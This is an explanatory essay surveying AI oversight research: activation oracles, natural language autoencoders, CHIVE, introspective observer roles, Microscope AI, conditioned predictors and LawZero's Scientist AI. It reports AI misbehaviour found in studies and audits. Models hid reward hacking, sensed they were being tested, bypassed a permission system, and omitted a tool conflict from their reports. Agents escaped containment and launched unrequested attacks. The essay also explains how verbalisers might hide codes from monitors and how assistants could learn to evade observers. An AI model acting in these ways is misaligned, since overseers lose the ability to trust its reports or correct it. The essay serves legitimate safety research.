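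Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the oracle can be trained only on questions whose answers researchers can find out, so an overseer has to hope that it generalises to the questions she cares about.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and then answers from that text, as anyone who had read it could. If an overseer asked whether the target thinks a user is angry, such an oracle would give its own assessment of the user's message. The human simulator in the SmartVault has much the same fault.

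Bauer and colleagues also suspect that a widely used set of training questions encourages oracles to guess, because many of the questions ask for details of a prompt that may be hard to recover from the activations, and the oracle has to answer anyway. They had a language model write new questions instead. It split a model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part, choosing questions that couldn't be answered from the text of the first part but might be answered from its activations.

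To measure the effect of their changes, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests for oracles on which guessing scores zero. The new questions alone raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. At first the oracle invented more details because it made more specific claims, but later changes raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. They found that oracles still hallucinate frequently, and that in many settings an overseer could learn the same thing by reading the target's written reasoning.

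### How sure is the oracle?

Frequent errors would matter less if the overseer could tell which answers to distrust. Torrielli and colleagues studied this in a test with known answers, using target models trained to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. An oracle received only the activations and had to name the word, which was one of 20, so guessing from the list would succeed 5% of the time. They tried four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each method of estimating confidence.

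The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
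| Probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Another gave two answers about a model that was hiding the word "blue", one right and one wrong, and claimed 100% confidence in both. Measuring confidence by how often repeated samples agreed gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

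Scoring the 20 words directly works best, partly because it excludes generic words such as "secret" and "password". But an auditor looking for a hidden objective has no list of candidates and has to use something like repeated sampling. In a similar secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items passed. So out of 1,000 questions, the auditor would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, compared with 466 correct and 534 wrong if she took single answers. Checking for agreement also can't detect a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

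### Rebuilding the activation from the text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, need no answer key. A verbaliser reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $R(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

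For each activation, the verbaliser writes several descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation most closely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

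A distance calculation, rather than a person, scores the text. As in imitative generalisation, the text scores well if it helps a reader make predictions, but here the reader is a network that learns alongside the writer.

The formula doesn't require readable English. In early runs, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of a passage of text. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving far from this starting point. The readable style therefore came from one model's guesses about another model's internal state, and no one had checked those guesses against any activation.

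Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewriting descriptions and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. If the verbaliser encoded information in word order or punctuation, paraphrasing should destroy that information. Paraphrasing, shuffling the points and translating into French caused only small losses, which didn't grow during training. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, caused larger losses, but those changes also remove content. The researchers found little evidence of a code, though they think enough further training would probably produce one.

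These checks would miss a code that depends on meaning rather than wording. If a verbaliser consistently mentioned the wrong king for a certain kind of text, the French translation would mention the wrong king too, and the reconstructor could still use that error.

### What Anthropic's audits found

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the method's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess a user's "real" native language. The researchers then traced the behavior to training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers.

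In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on that. A separate method that traces how internal features influence an output supported this account. In both cases, the description supplied a hypothesis and other evidence confirmed it.

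The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect anything that affects the output. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

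Auditors particularly want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it might then behave better than it would in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion in its output. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

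These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. A transcript is flagged if any one of 50 descriptions is flagged, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The sample can also miss a suspicion. On one evaluation, which tested whether the model would blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared more often in the model's own output than in the descriptions. The measurement is more useful for comparing two evaluations than for determining what the model believed in either.

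In a further test, an AI agent had to discover why a model behaved strangely, and researchers had planted the answer. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an autoencoder could succeed without seeing any training data, typically by getting the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then finding "known reward model biases" in the autoencoder's descriptions. Sparse autoencoders, which had also failed on Pando, didn't reliably help.

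The autoencoder helped only under some conditions. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training found the invented study almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. When the researchers trained the autoencoder on a later layer, it failed to mention reward models. Because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under audit, its parameters already contained the study. That hardly matters to an auditor who only needs a lead, but it weakens any claim about what the model was representing at a particular word.

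### Useful descriptions that aren't true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned that their descriptions contain many confabulations, or claims that the source doesn't support. They found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues separately measured the usefulness and truth of descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One language-model judge used only the description to answer questions about the original text, such as its topic or whether it named a person. Another compared each claim in the description with the text. A third counted writing defects,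 such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

| Target model | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The two results are compatible. In one source text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name first as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a judge could still tell from the description that the text concerns somebody's real name.

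A made-up calculation shows why reconstruction can reward a false description. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for "somebody's real name" and one for "a surname ending in -zell", and its value is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor converts the true description "gives a performer's real name" into (1, 0), which has a squared error of 0.8. It converts the false description "his real name is Tracy Ellzell" into (0.8, 0.6), which has a squared error of 0.08. The false description scores better because it includes information about the surname's ending.

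The original experiments fit this account. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, deleting true ones harmed reconstruction most. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims, so the related ones were helping reconstruction somewhat. Years earlier, Andreas and colleagues had similarly found that sentences describing images wrongly still helped a network classify them.

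The reconstruction score doesn't depend on any reader's approval, so it doesn't reward a verbaliser for reassuring an overseer or confirming what she already believes. This removes the pressure that makes approval-trained agents persuasive. But the score rewards truth and clear writing only as far as they help the reconstructor.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models to see how it changes the descriptions. Unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index averaging the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Anthropic, using a different judge, had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat on its own models. Better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either study, but the increase that Lek and colleagues found may depend on the model or the method of measurement.

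Much of the confabulation probably dates from before this training. Claude could see the whole passage when it wrote the starting summaries, but the verbaliser had to learn to reproduce them from a single activation, which can't contain every detail. The verbaliser may have learned to guess the missing details, as Bauer and colleagues suspect of oracles.

An autoencoder's starting point also affected how plausible its descriptions were in a study that Lek and colleagues cite. Autoencoders with different starting points rebuilt activations about equally well, so a developer could not have used the reconstruction score to pick out the one with more plausible descriptions. In the same study, claims became less plausible during ordinary training.

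The judge compared claims with the source text, so the 76% to 93% may not be the rate of false statements about the *model*, which may have thoughts that the text doesn't contain. For example, if a model planned to end the next line in "rabbit" but the text stopped before that line, a true report of the plan would count as unsupported. An overseer wants a verbaliser to report such thoughts. Three invented names for one man are harder to explain this way, and an overseer who finds them has no obvious reason to trust the claims she can't check.

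### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues also identify information that the reconstruction score ignores. Suppose that an activation points north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a description correctly says "east or west". This rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. If every activation and guess has length 1, the lowest expected error is

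$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$. Here that average is zero with or without the description, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser earns nothing for its true statement.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text:

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

The reconstructor has to separate the activation $h$ from the random noise $\epsilon$. The more the verbaliser's text helps with this, the higher its reward, which is summed over many noise levels. Suppose the true direction is east, $a$ and $b$ are equal, and the noisy copy is (0.9, 0.8), which lies between east and north. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.45, 0.38), with a squared error of 0.45. The description "east or west" rules out north, so the estimate moves to (0.85, 0), the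 error falls to 0.02, and the verbaliser now gets a reward for this true statement.

| Target model and method | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original reward | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, original reward | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
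| Apertus-v1.5-8B, original reward | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as those from the original reward and contained fewer confabulations, but most of their claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase in confabulation that the original reward had caused. It isn't clear why Flow-NLA helps, because it also rewards whatever text makes the activation easier to recover. Lek and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee supported claims, and they relied on automated judges throughout.

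They decided against training the verbaliser directly on the source text. That would penalise invented names, but it could also teach the verbaliser to describe the text instead of the activation.

### CHIVE

An overseer may not need every sentence of a description to be true if the description helps her predict what the model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts and has a language model look for surprising behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

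In one case, Gemma 3 explained a piece of code with the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. The input names apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed them `a` and `b`.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. In some conditions Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

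None of the three tools improved the predictions overall. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after another AI system spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. The tools did affect individual answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the `randomNum` case, the autoencoder's description helped by mentioning a random integer "between min and max". Other descriptions left out relevant information or were misleading.

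The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never connected them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, a judge found an explicit causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. An autoencoder is rewarded for describing a state, and a description can list what is in the state without covering what would happen if part of it were different.

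In a post on the results, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what they mean for Anthropic's safety reports, which use these tools. One report concluded that a model viewed its bypass of a permission system as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate, and a description of its activations doesn't establish this. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. They also note that most behaviours in CHIVE are simpler than those in the safety reports, and that more complex ones might show up more clearly in activations. The tools' failure on simple cases gives little reason to expect this.

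### Scoring answers against behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues put the same experiments to better use by training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models also became better at judging whether a hint had changed their answer, a task they hadn't been trained on.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) develops this into a method of oversight by adding an "observer" role to a language model, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. An overseer can question the observer at any point in a conversation, and the assistant never sees the exchange. The observer and the assistant share parameters, so the observer has access to both the text of the assistant's answers and the computation behind them.

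Training has two stages. In the first, the observer learns from answers that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes about the assistant. Some are predictions, which Haiku bases on five sampled responses that the observer doesn't see. Others concern a hidden instruction, such as an order to talk like a pirate, which the observer has to infer from the response. In the second stage, the observer reasons before it answers and earns a reward for correct predictions. One task uses CHIVE's edits. If the assistant shows a behaviour in a fraction $p$ of its sampled responses to an edited prompt, and the observer predicts $q$, the reward is in essence

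$$-(q-p)^2$$

For a behaviour that appears in 24 of 30 responses, a prediction of 0.7 scores −0.01 and a prediction of 0.2 scores −0.36. Predictions are scored against the assistant's actual behaviour, so an answer gets no extra credit for being reassuring. However, another model has to decide whether each response shows the behaviour.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, and tested whether the observer could detect sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. None of the tests came from the observer's training data. The scores are average AUROCs after the first stage of training.

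| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant to be honest | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reads the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that sharing parameters with the assistant helps, since the larger models saw the same training examples and did much worse. Training the observer also raised the score for simply asking the assistant from 0.776 to 0.892, though the experiments don't show why. The second stage of training was less successful. When the observer reasoned before answering, it scored 0.823, about the same as a much larger model that only read the conversation.

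*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* acknowledges that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant from the outside, as one person learns another's habits, without reporting anything about the assistant's internal state. This may not matter to an overseer who wants to know whether the assistant just lied. But each test question had only two possible answers, and nobody measured the accuracy of explanations the observer gave in its own words. The results also come from one model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 examples.

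The method can score an answer only if someone can check it by running the assistant and observing its behavior. Developers can test whether the assistant would repeat a false claim after a change to the prompt, but not whether the diamond is still in the vault, because no number of sampled responses would settle that.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. An overseer could still use a report to decide which conversations to investigate, as Anthropic did when a description that mentioned Russian led it to the faulty training examples.

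## Can a model be confined to analysing data?

Some researchers would build a model that only analyses data and let people make the decisions, rather than watch an assistant that might learn to evade its observer. If training never rewards a model for the effects of its outputs, the model has no direct reason to favour outputs that please or manipulate people. Three proposals take this approach, and each needs a different kind of interpretability because each gives people something different to read.

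### Microscope AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes Microscope AI, in which people learn from what is inside a model instead of acting on its outputs. Developers train a predictor on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it only predicts. They then use the tools to find out what it has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. The idea builds on an observation by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares a network to a telescope because people who study a network learn about its data as well as the network itself.

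A hospital might train a predictor on patient records and find that the predictor combines two test results to predict a complication. Doctors could then look for that combination themselves and switch off the predictor. The AlphaZero study came close to this, since the grandmasters learned from the program's concepts and then chose their own moves.

The doctors depend on tools that read the network faithfully, and most claims in the verbalisers' descriptions had no support in the source text. But the doctors can test a claim about the data directly. If the two results predict the complication in new patients, the doctors have learned something true even if the description is wrong about the network.

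It is harder to check that the predictor only predicts. Hubinger doubts that modelling can be cleanly separated from optimising. A model that can answer "What is this player's best move?" probably has to search for good moves, so an inspector who finds a search inside the network has not necessarily found a goal. She would have to determine whether the search predicts somebody else's choice or steers the predictor's own outputs.

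### Predicting text under chosen circumstances

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) would use the model's outputs, but only as predictions. They start from a language model trained to predict text, and compare the process that collected the text to a camera pointed at the world. A user conditions the model by giving it an observation, such as that a researcher has started a project, and asks what the camera would record a year later. The model produces a document that would probably exist in those circumstances.

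The method is meant to work even if nobody can extract what the predictor has inferred internally, so users can condition only on observations. The owner of the SmartVault could specify that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is in the room. The model then infers whatever would best explain the observation, which may not be what the user intended. Suppose the observation is that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, but if its data includes the fact that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer an earthquake.

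The user therefore needs to know whose writing the model is predicting, and in what circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that it will predict the output of another AI system without anyone realising. Asking for better work can make this more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems write 10% of research papers, and that 5% of their papers are exceptional, against 0.1% of people's. A user who asks for an exceptional paper is then asking for one that an AI system wrote with a probability of

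$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.001} \approx 85\%$$

If a model predicts a paper by an AI system that would deceive its readers, an accurate prediction will deceive them too. The proposed remedy is to give the model conditions that suggest human authors. Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach the safest known way to get slightly superhuman work from language models, partly because prediction is a simple objective. They were unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after training on human ratings.

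### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing at the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part system in which a world model generates theories to explain data and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), specifies what the central component, the Predictor, should learn.

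Before training, a program sorts the data into two kinds of record. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. From the dataset $D$, the Predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement $y$ in a context $x$:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

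For each recorded claim, training also has to consider whether the claim is true, as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

Suppose that 30% of amateur poems are good, and that poets' friends praise 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. A model that imitates the friends will praise about 85% of poems. The Predictor should treat a friend's praise as evidence, and estimate the chance that a praised poem is good as

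$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 34\%$$

which is hardly more than it would estimate without the praise.

The person asking receives a probability and can also see the statements behind it. A second model, the Explainer, generates statements that might bear on the question, the Predictor estimates how likely they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. If the owner of the SmartVault asks whether her diamond is in the room, the Explainer might generate the statement "someone has replaced the camera feed". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 30%, and gives the diamond a 10% chance of being there if the feed is fake and a 98% chance if it is genuine. The owner receives an answer of 72%, and she can see that most of the doubt comes from the possibility that the feed is fake.

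These statements go into the calculation, unlike the reasons from the bank's second program. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would also penalise a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities would be inconsistent.

All this requires sentences to have the same meaning in the Predictor as they have for the reader. "The feed is genuine" might have come to mean "a careful person would conclude that the feed is genuine", which would make the Predictor a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues reply that a single fact explains many records, including measurements, translations and the claims of people who disagree, so a distorted meaning would account for the data less efficiently.

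This resembles the argument that the direct translator is simpler, and it has a similar weakness. Both meanings fit the data unless some measurement shows that people were wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They treat the intended meanings as an assumption that developers will have to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

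Bengio and colleagues also use "honest" in a different sense from Friedl and colleagues, whose definition depends on the model's own beliefs. Training can't score those beliefs directly if developers can't see them. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates the probability the data support, with no strategy behind its answers. They allow that its hidden layers might contain conclusions that never appear in its answers, which wouldn't violate their condition on overconfidence.

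### Predicting people who flatter

A good predictor of human text has to model people who please and persuade. In the poem example, the Predictor can discount the friends' praise only if it has learned how often they praise bad poems. It could use the same knowledge to answer "Which review would this poet like best?" Anyone who sent the poet that review would have built a system that flatters, even though the Predictor in it is honest.

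Bengio and colleagues argue that people can in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction from the Predictor by querying it for the probability of each possible next word. They also state that their guarantees don't stop people from using the Predictor inside an agent.

With a conditioned model, a user can get flattery without asking for it. If she pastes in a conversation in which an assistant praised three weak poems, the most probable continuation is praise for a fourth. The model would be predicting accurately, but she might mistake the prediction for an opinion of her poem. Scientist AI is meant to prevent this confusion by separating claims from facts, which works only if the Predictor has learned to separate them.

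### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A loss on past data can't reward influence, because nothing the model does will change the past. A loss on future events can. Suppose that a system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they panic and the chance is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected logarithmic losses differ:

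$$-0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9 \approx 0.33, \qquad -0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 \approx 0.06$$

A developer who scored forecasts by their accuracy after publication would reward the system for causing the run it predicted. This score selects for manipulation even though it doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed having an AI forecast as if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world, so that it couldn't choose a prediction about an election, for example, for its effect on voters. The forecast is then for a world in which nobody reads it, and it may be wrong once people do.

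The 2026 version lets the Predictor take its own influence into account, but keeps that influence out of training. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions according to how well their published forecasts turned out. Later events can go into the dataset for a later run. When the system publishes a forecast $q$, the forecast should still be right after people have seen it:

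$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{the system publishes } q\big)$$

In the bank example, 10% and 99% both satisfy this, but in other cases no forecast does. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the published chance of a traffic jam is 50% or more, which cuts the real chance to 20%. When the published chance is lower, they crowd onto the road and raise the real chance to 80%. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, and 50% has the smallest error.

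Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to separate code, the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which would be 10% for the bank. That rule seems sensible, but using it means deciding what should happen to the bank, which cannot be settled by data analysis alone.

### Failures that samples miss

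The scaffold also screens each answer before release. It queries the Predictor for how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. Raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, so a limit of 0.5 would block the release. But ten releases that add 0.4 each would all pass, and if their effects add up, together they would raise a 1% risk to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that anyone who builds the system must show how the effects of separate releases combine.

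The check also fails if the Predictor underestimates harm. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too far despite the check:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by loss, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ should be small because training never rewards consequences, and that $R$ should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, which requires the Predictor to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were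 independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes often have a common cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 had learned that gently worded advice is harmless, that one error could produce all 10,000 misjudgments, and the share would be one in 1,000. How small $R$ is depends on how often mistakes share a cause. Bengio and colleagues say that neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice.

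Testing can show that $R$ is too large, but it can't establish that $R$ is small. A developer who trained 20 Predictors and found none of them dangerous could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of dangerous Predictors is below about 14%. Each Predictor would also have been tested on only a sample of questions. Bengio and colleagues expect any finished Predictor to be overconfident on some rare questions, much as an established theory can fail when experiments reach new conditions.

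The theorem doesn't cover harm from one bad forecast, such as a wrong estimate of whether a dam will hold. LawZero lists such honest mistakes among the risks outside the argument, along with deliberate misuse and larger agents built on the Predictor.

### Keeping the analyses people like

Suppose a hospital director asks a model whether a new ward has reduced deaths. The ward has made no difference, and nobody has trained the model to please the director. The answer depends partly on which patients the model compares, and although every choice it makes is defensible, 20% of its analyses favour the ward.

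She would like good news, so she runs the analysis several times and presents a favourable result if she gets one. With one run, she has a 20% chance of presenting a wrong conclusion. With five runs the chance is $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$, and with ten it is 89%. The model was selected for accuracy, but the conclusion that reaches the hospital's board has also been selected for her approval.

The effect grows if the analyses she keeps train the next model. Suppose that she keeps every favourable analysis and half of the others, and that each new model imitates what she kept. The odds of a favourable analysis then double with every round:

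| Round of selection | Favourable analyses |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |

She never writes or directly rewards a misleading sentence, and after four rounds she has an agent trained on approval that writes in the style of an analyst.

The rules for Scientist AI forbid developers to rank or select Predictors based on the consequences of deploying their answers, and a reader's approval is presumably one of those consequences. This would stop the retraining, but the director could still run the analysis ten times, and a customer could still buy whichever of two honest products gives more welcome answers. Microscope AI is also open to this kind of selection, because the people who inspect a network decide which of its patterns are worth reporting.

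The director could choose the comparison before seeing any results, or show the board all ten analyses, about two of which would favour the ward. Scientist AI's averaging has a similar effect because it combines the explanations instead of letting the reader pick one. The director can still reword the question until she likes the answer, though. Later outcomes may also expose a bad choice, but perhaps not soon. Hubinger warns that if a bad idea takes a long time to fail, a system that maximises approval will look better than it is in the meantime.

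### The cost of not acting

People may want a model that does tasks for them, not one that only analyses data. Someone who asks for a repaired program or a booked flight wants the task done, and an agent that does it saves them the time of reading an analysis and acting on it. Whether people would be satisfied with analysis is, according to Hubinger, perhaps the biggest open question about Microscope AI. Microscope AI also wouldn't help with fine motor control, or with small decisions too numerous to pay people to make. A bank that had people spend one minute on each of a million card payments a day would need more than 2,000 of them working eight-hour shifts.

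Hubinger replies that the most valuable uses, such as running a company or directing research, may involve few decisions, so a person's time would be a small part of the cost. Some customers may pay extra to deal with a human decision-maker. People could also use what they learn from the predictor to build other systems safely.

The main reply in defence of Scientist AI is that agents can act under its supervision. The Predictor would estimate the harm from each action an agent proposed, and the scaffold would block any action whose estimated harm exceeded a limit. Bengio and colleagues add that research needs fewer agents than people assume, because probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments. Agents also have drawbacks. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio cited recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on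 tasks and launched cyber attacks that nobody had asked for.

Supervision is also expensive. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says the supervising AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, anyone running a leading agent would have to pay for a second model that is at least as capable. The 2026 design doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to train that second model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could match an ordinary language model given the same data and computing power, but they haven't tested this.

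LawZero started with about $30 million and hoped to demonstrate the method well enough for governments, donors or AI companies to fund it at full scale. In July 2026, it announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components (LawZero, 2026).

Even with enough funding, a supervised agent is not confined to analysis. The Predictor's estimates determine which actions go ahead, and each refusal has some downside for the agent's user. If a company chose between two such supervisors based on which interrupted its agents less often, it would tend to pick the one that underestimates harm.
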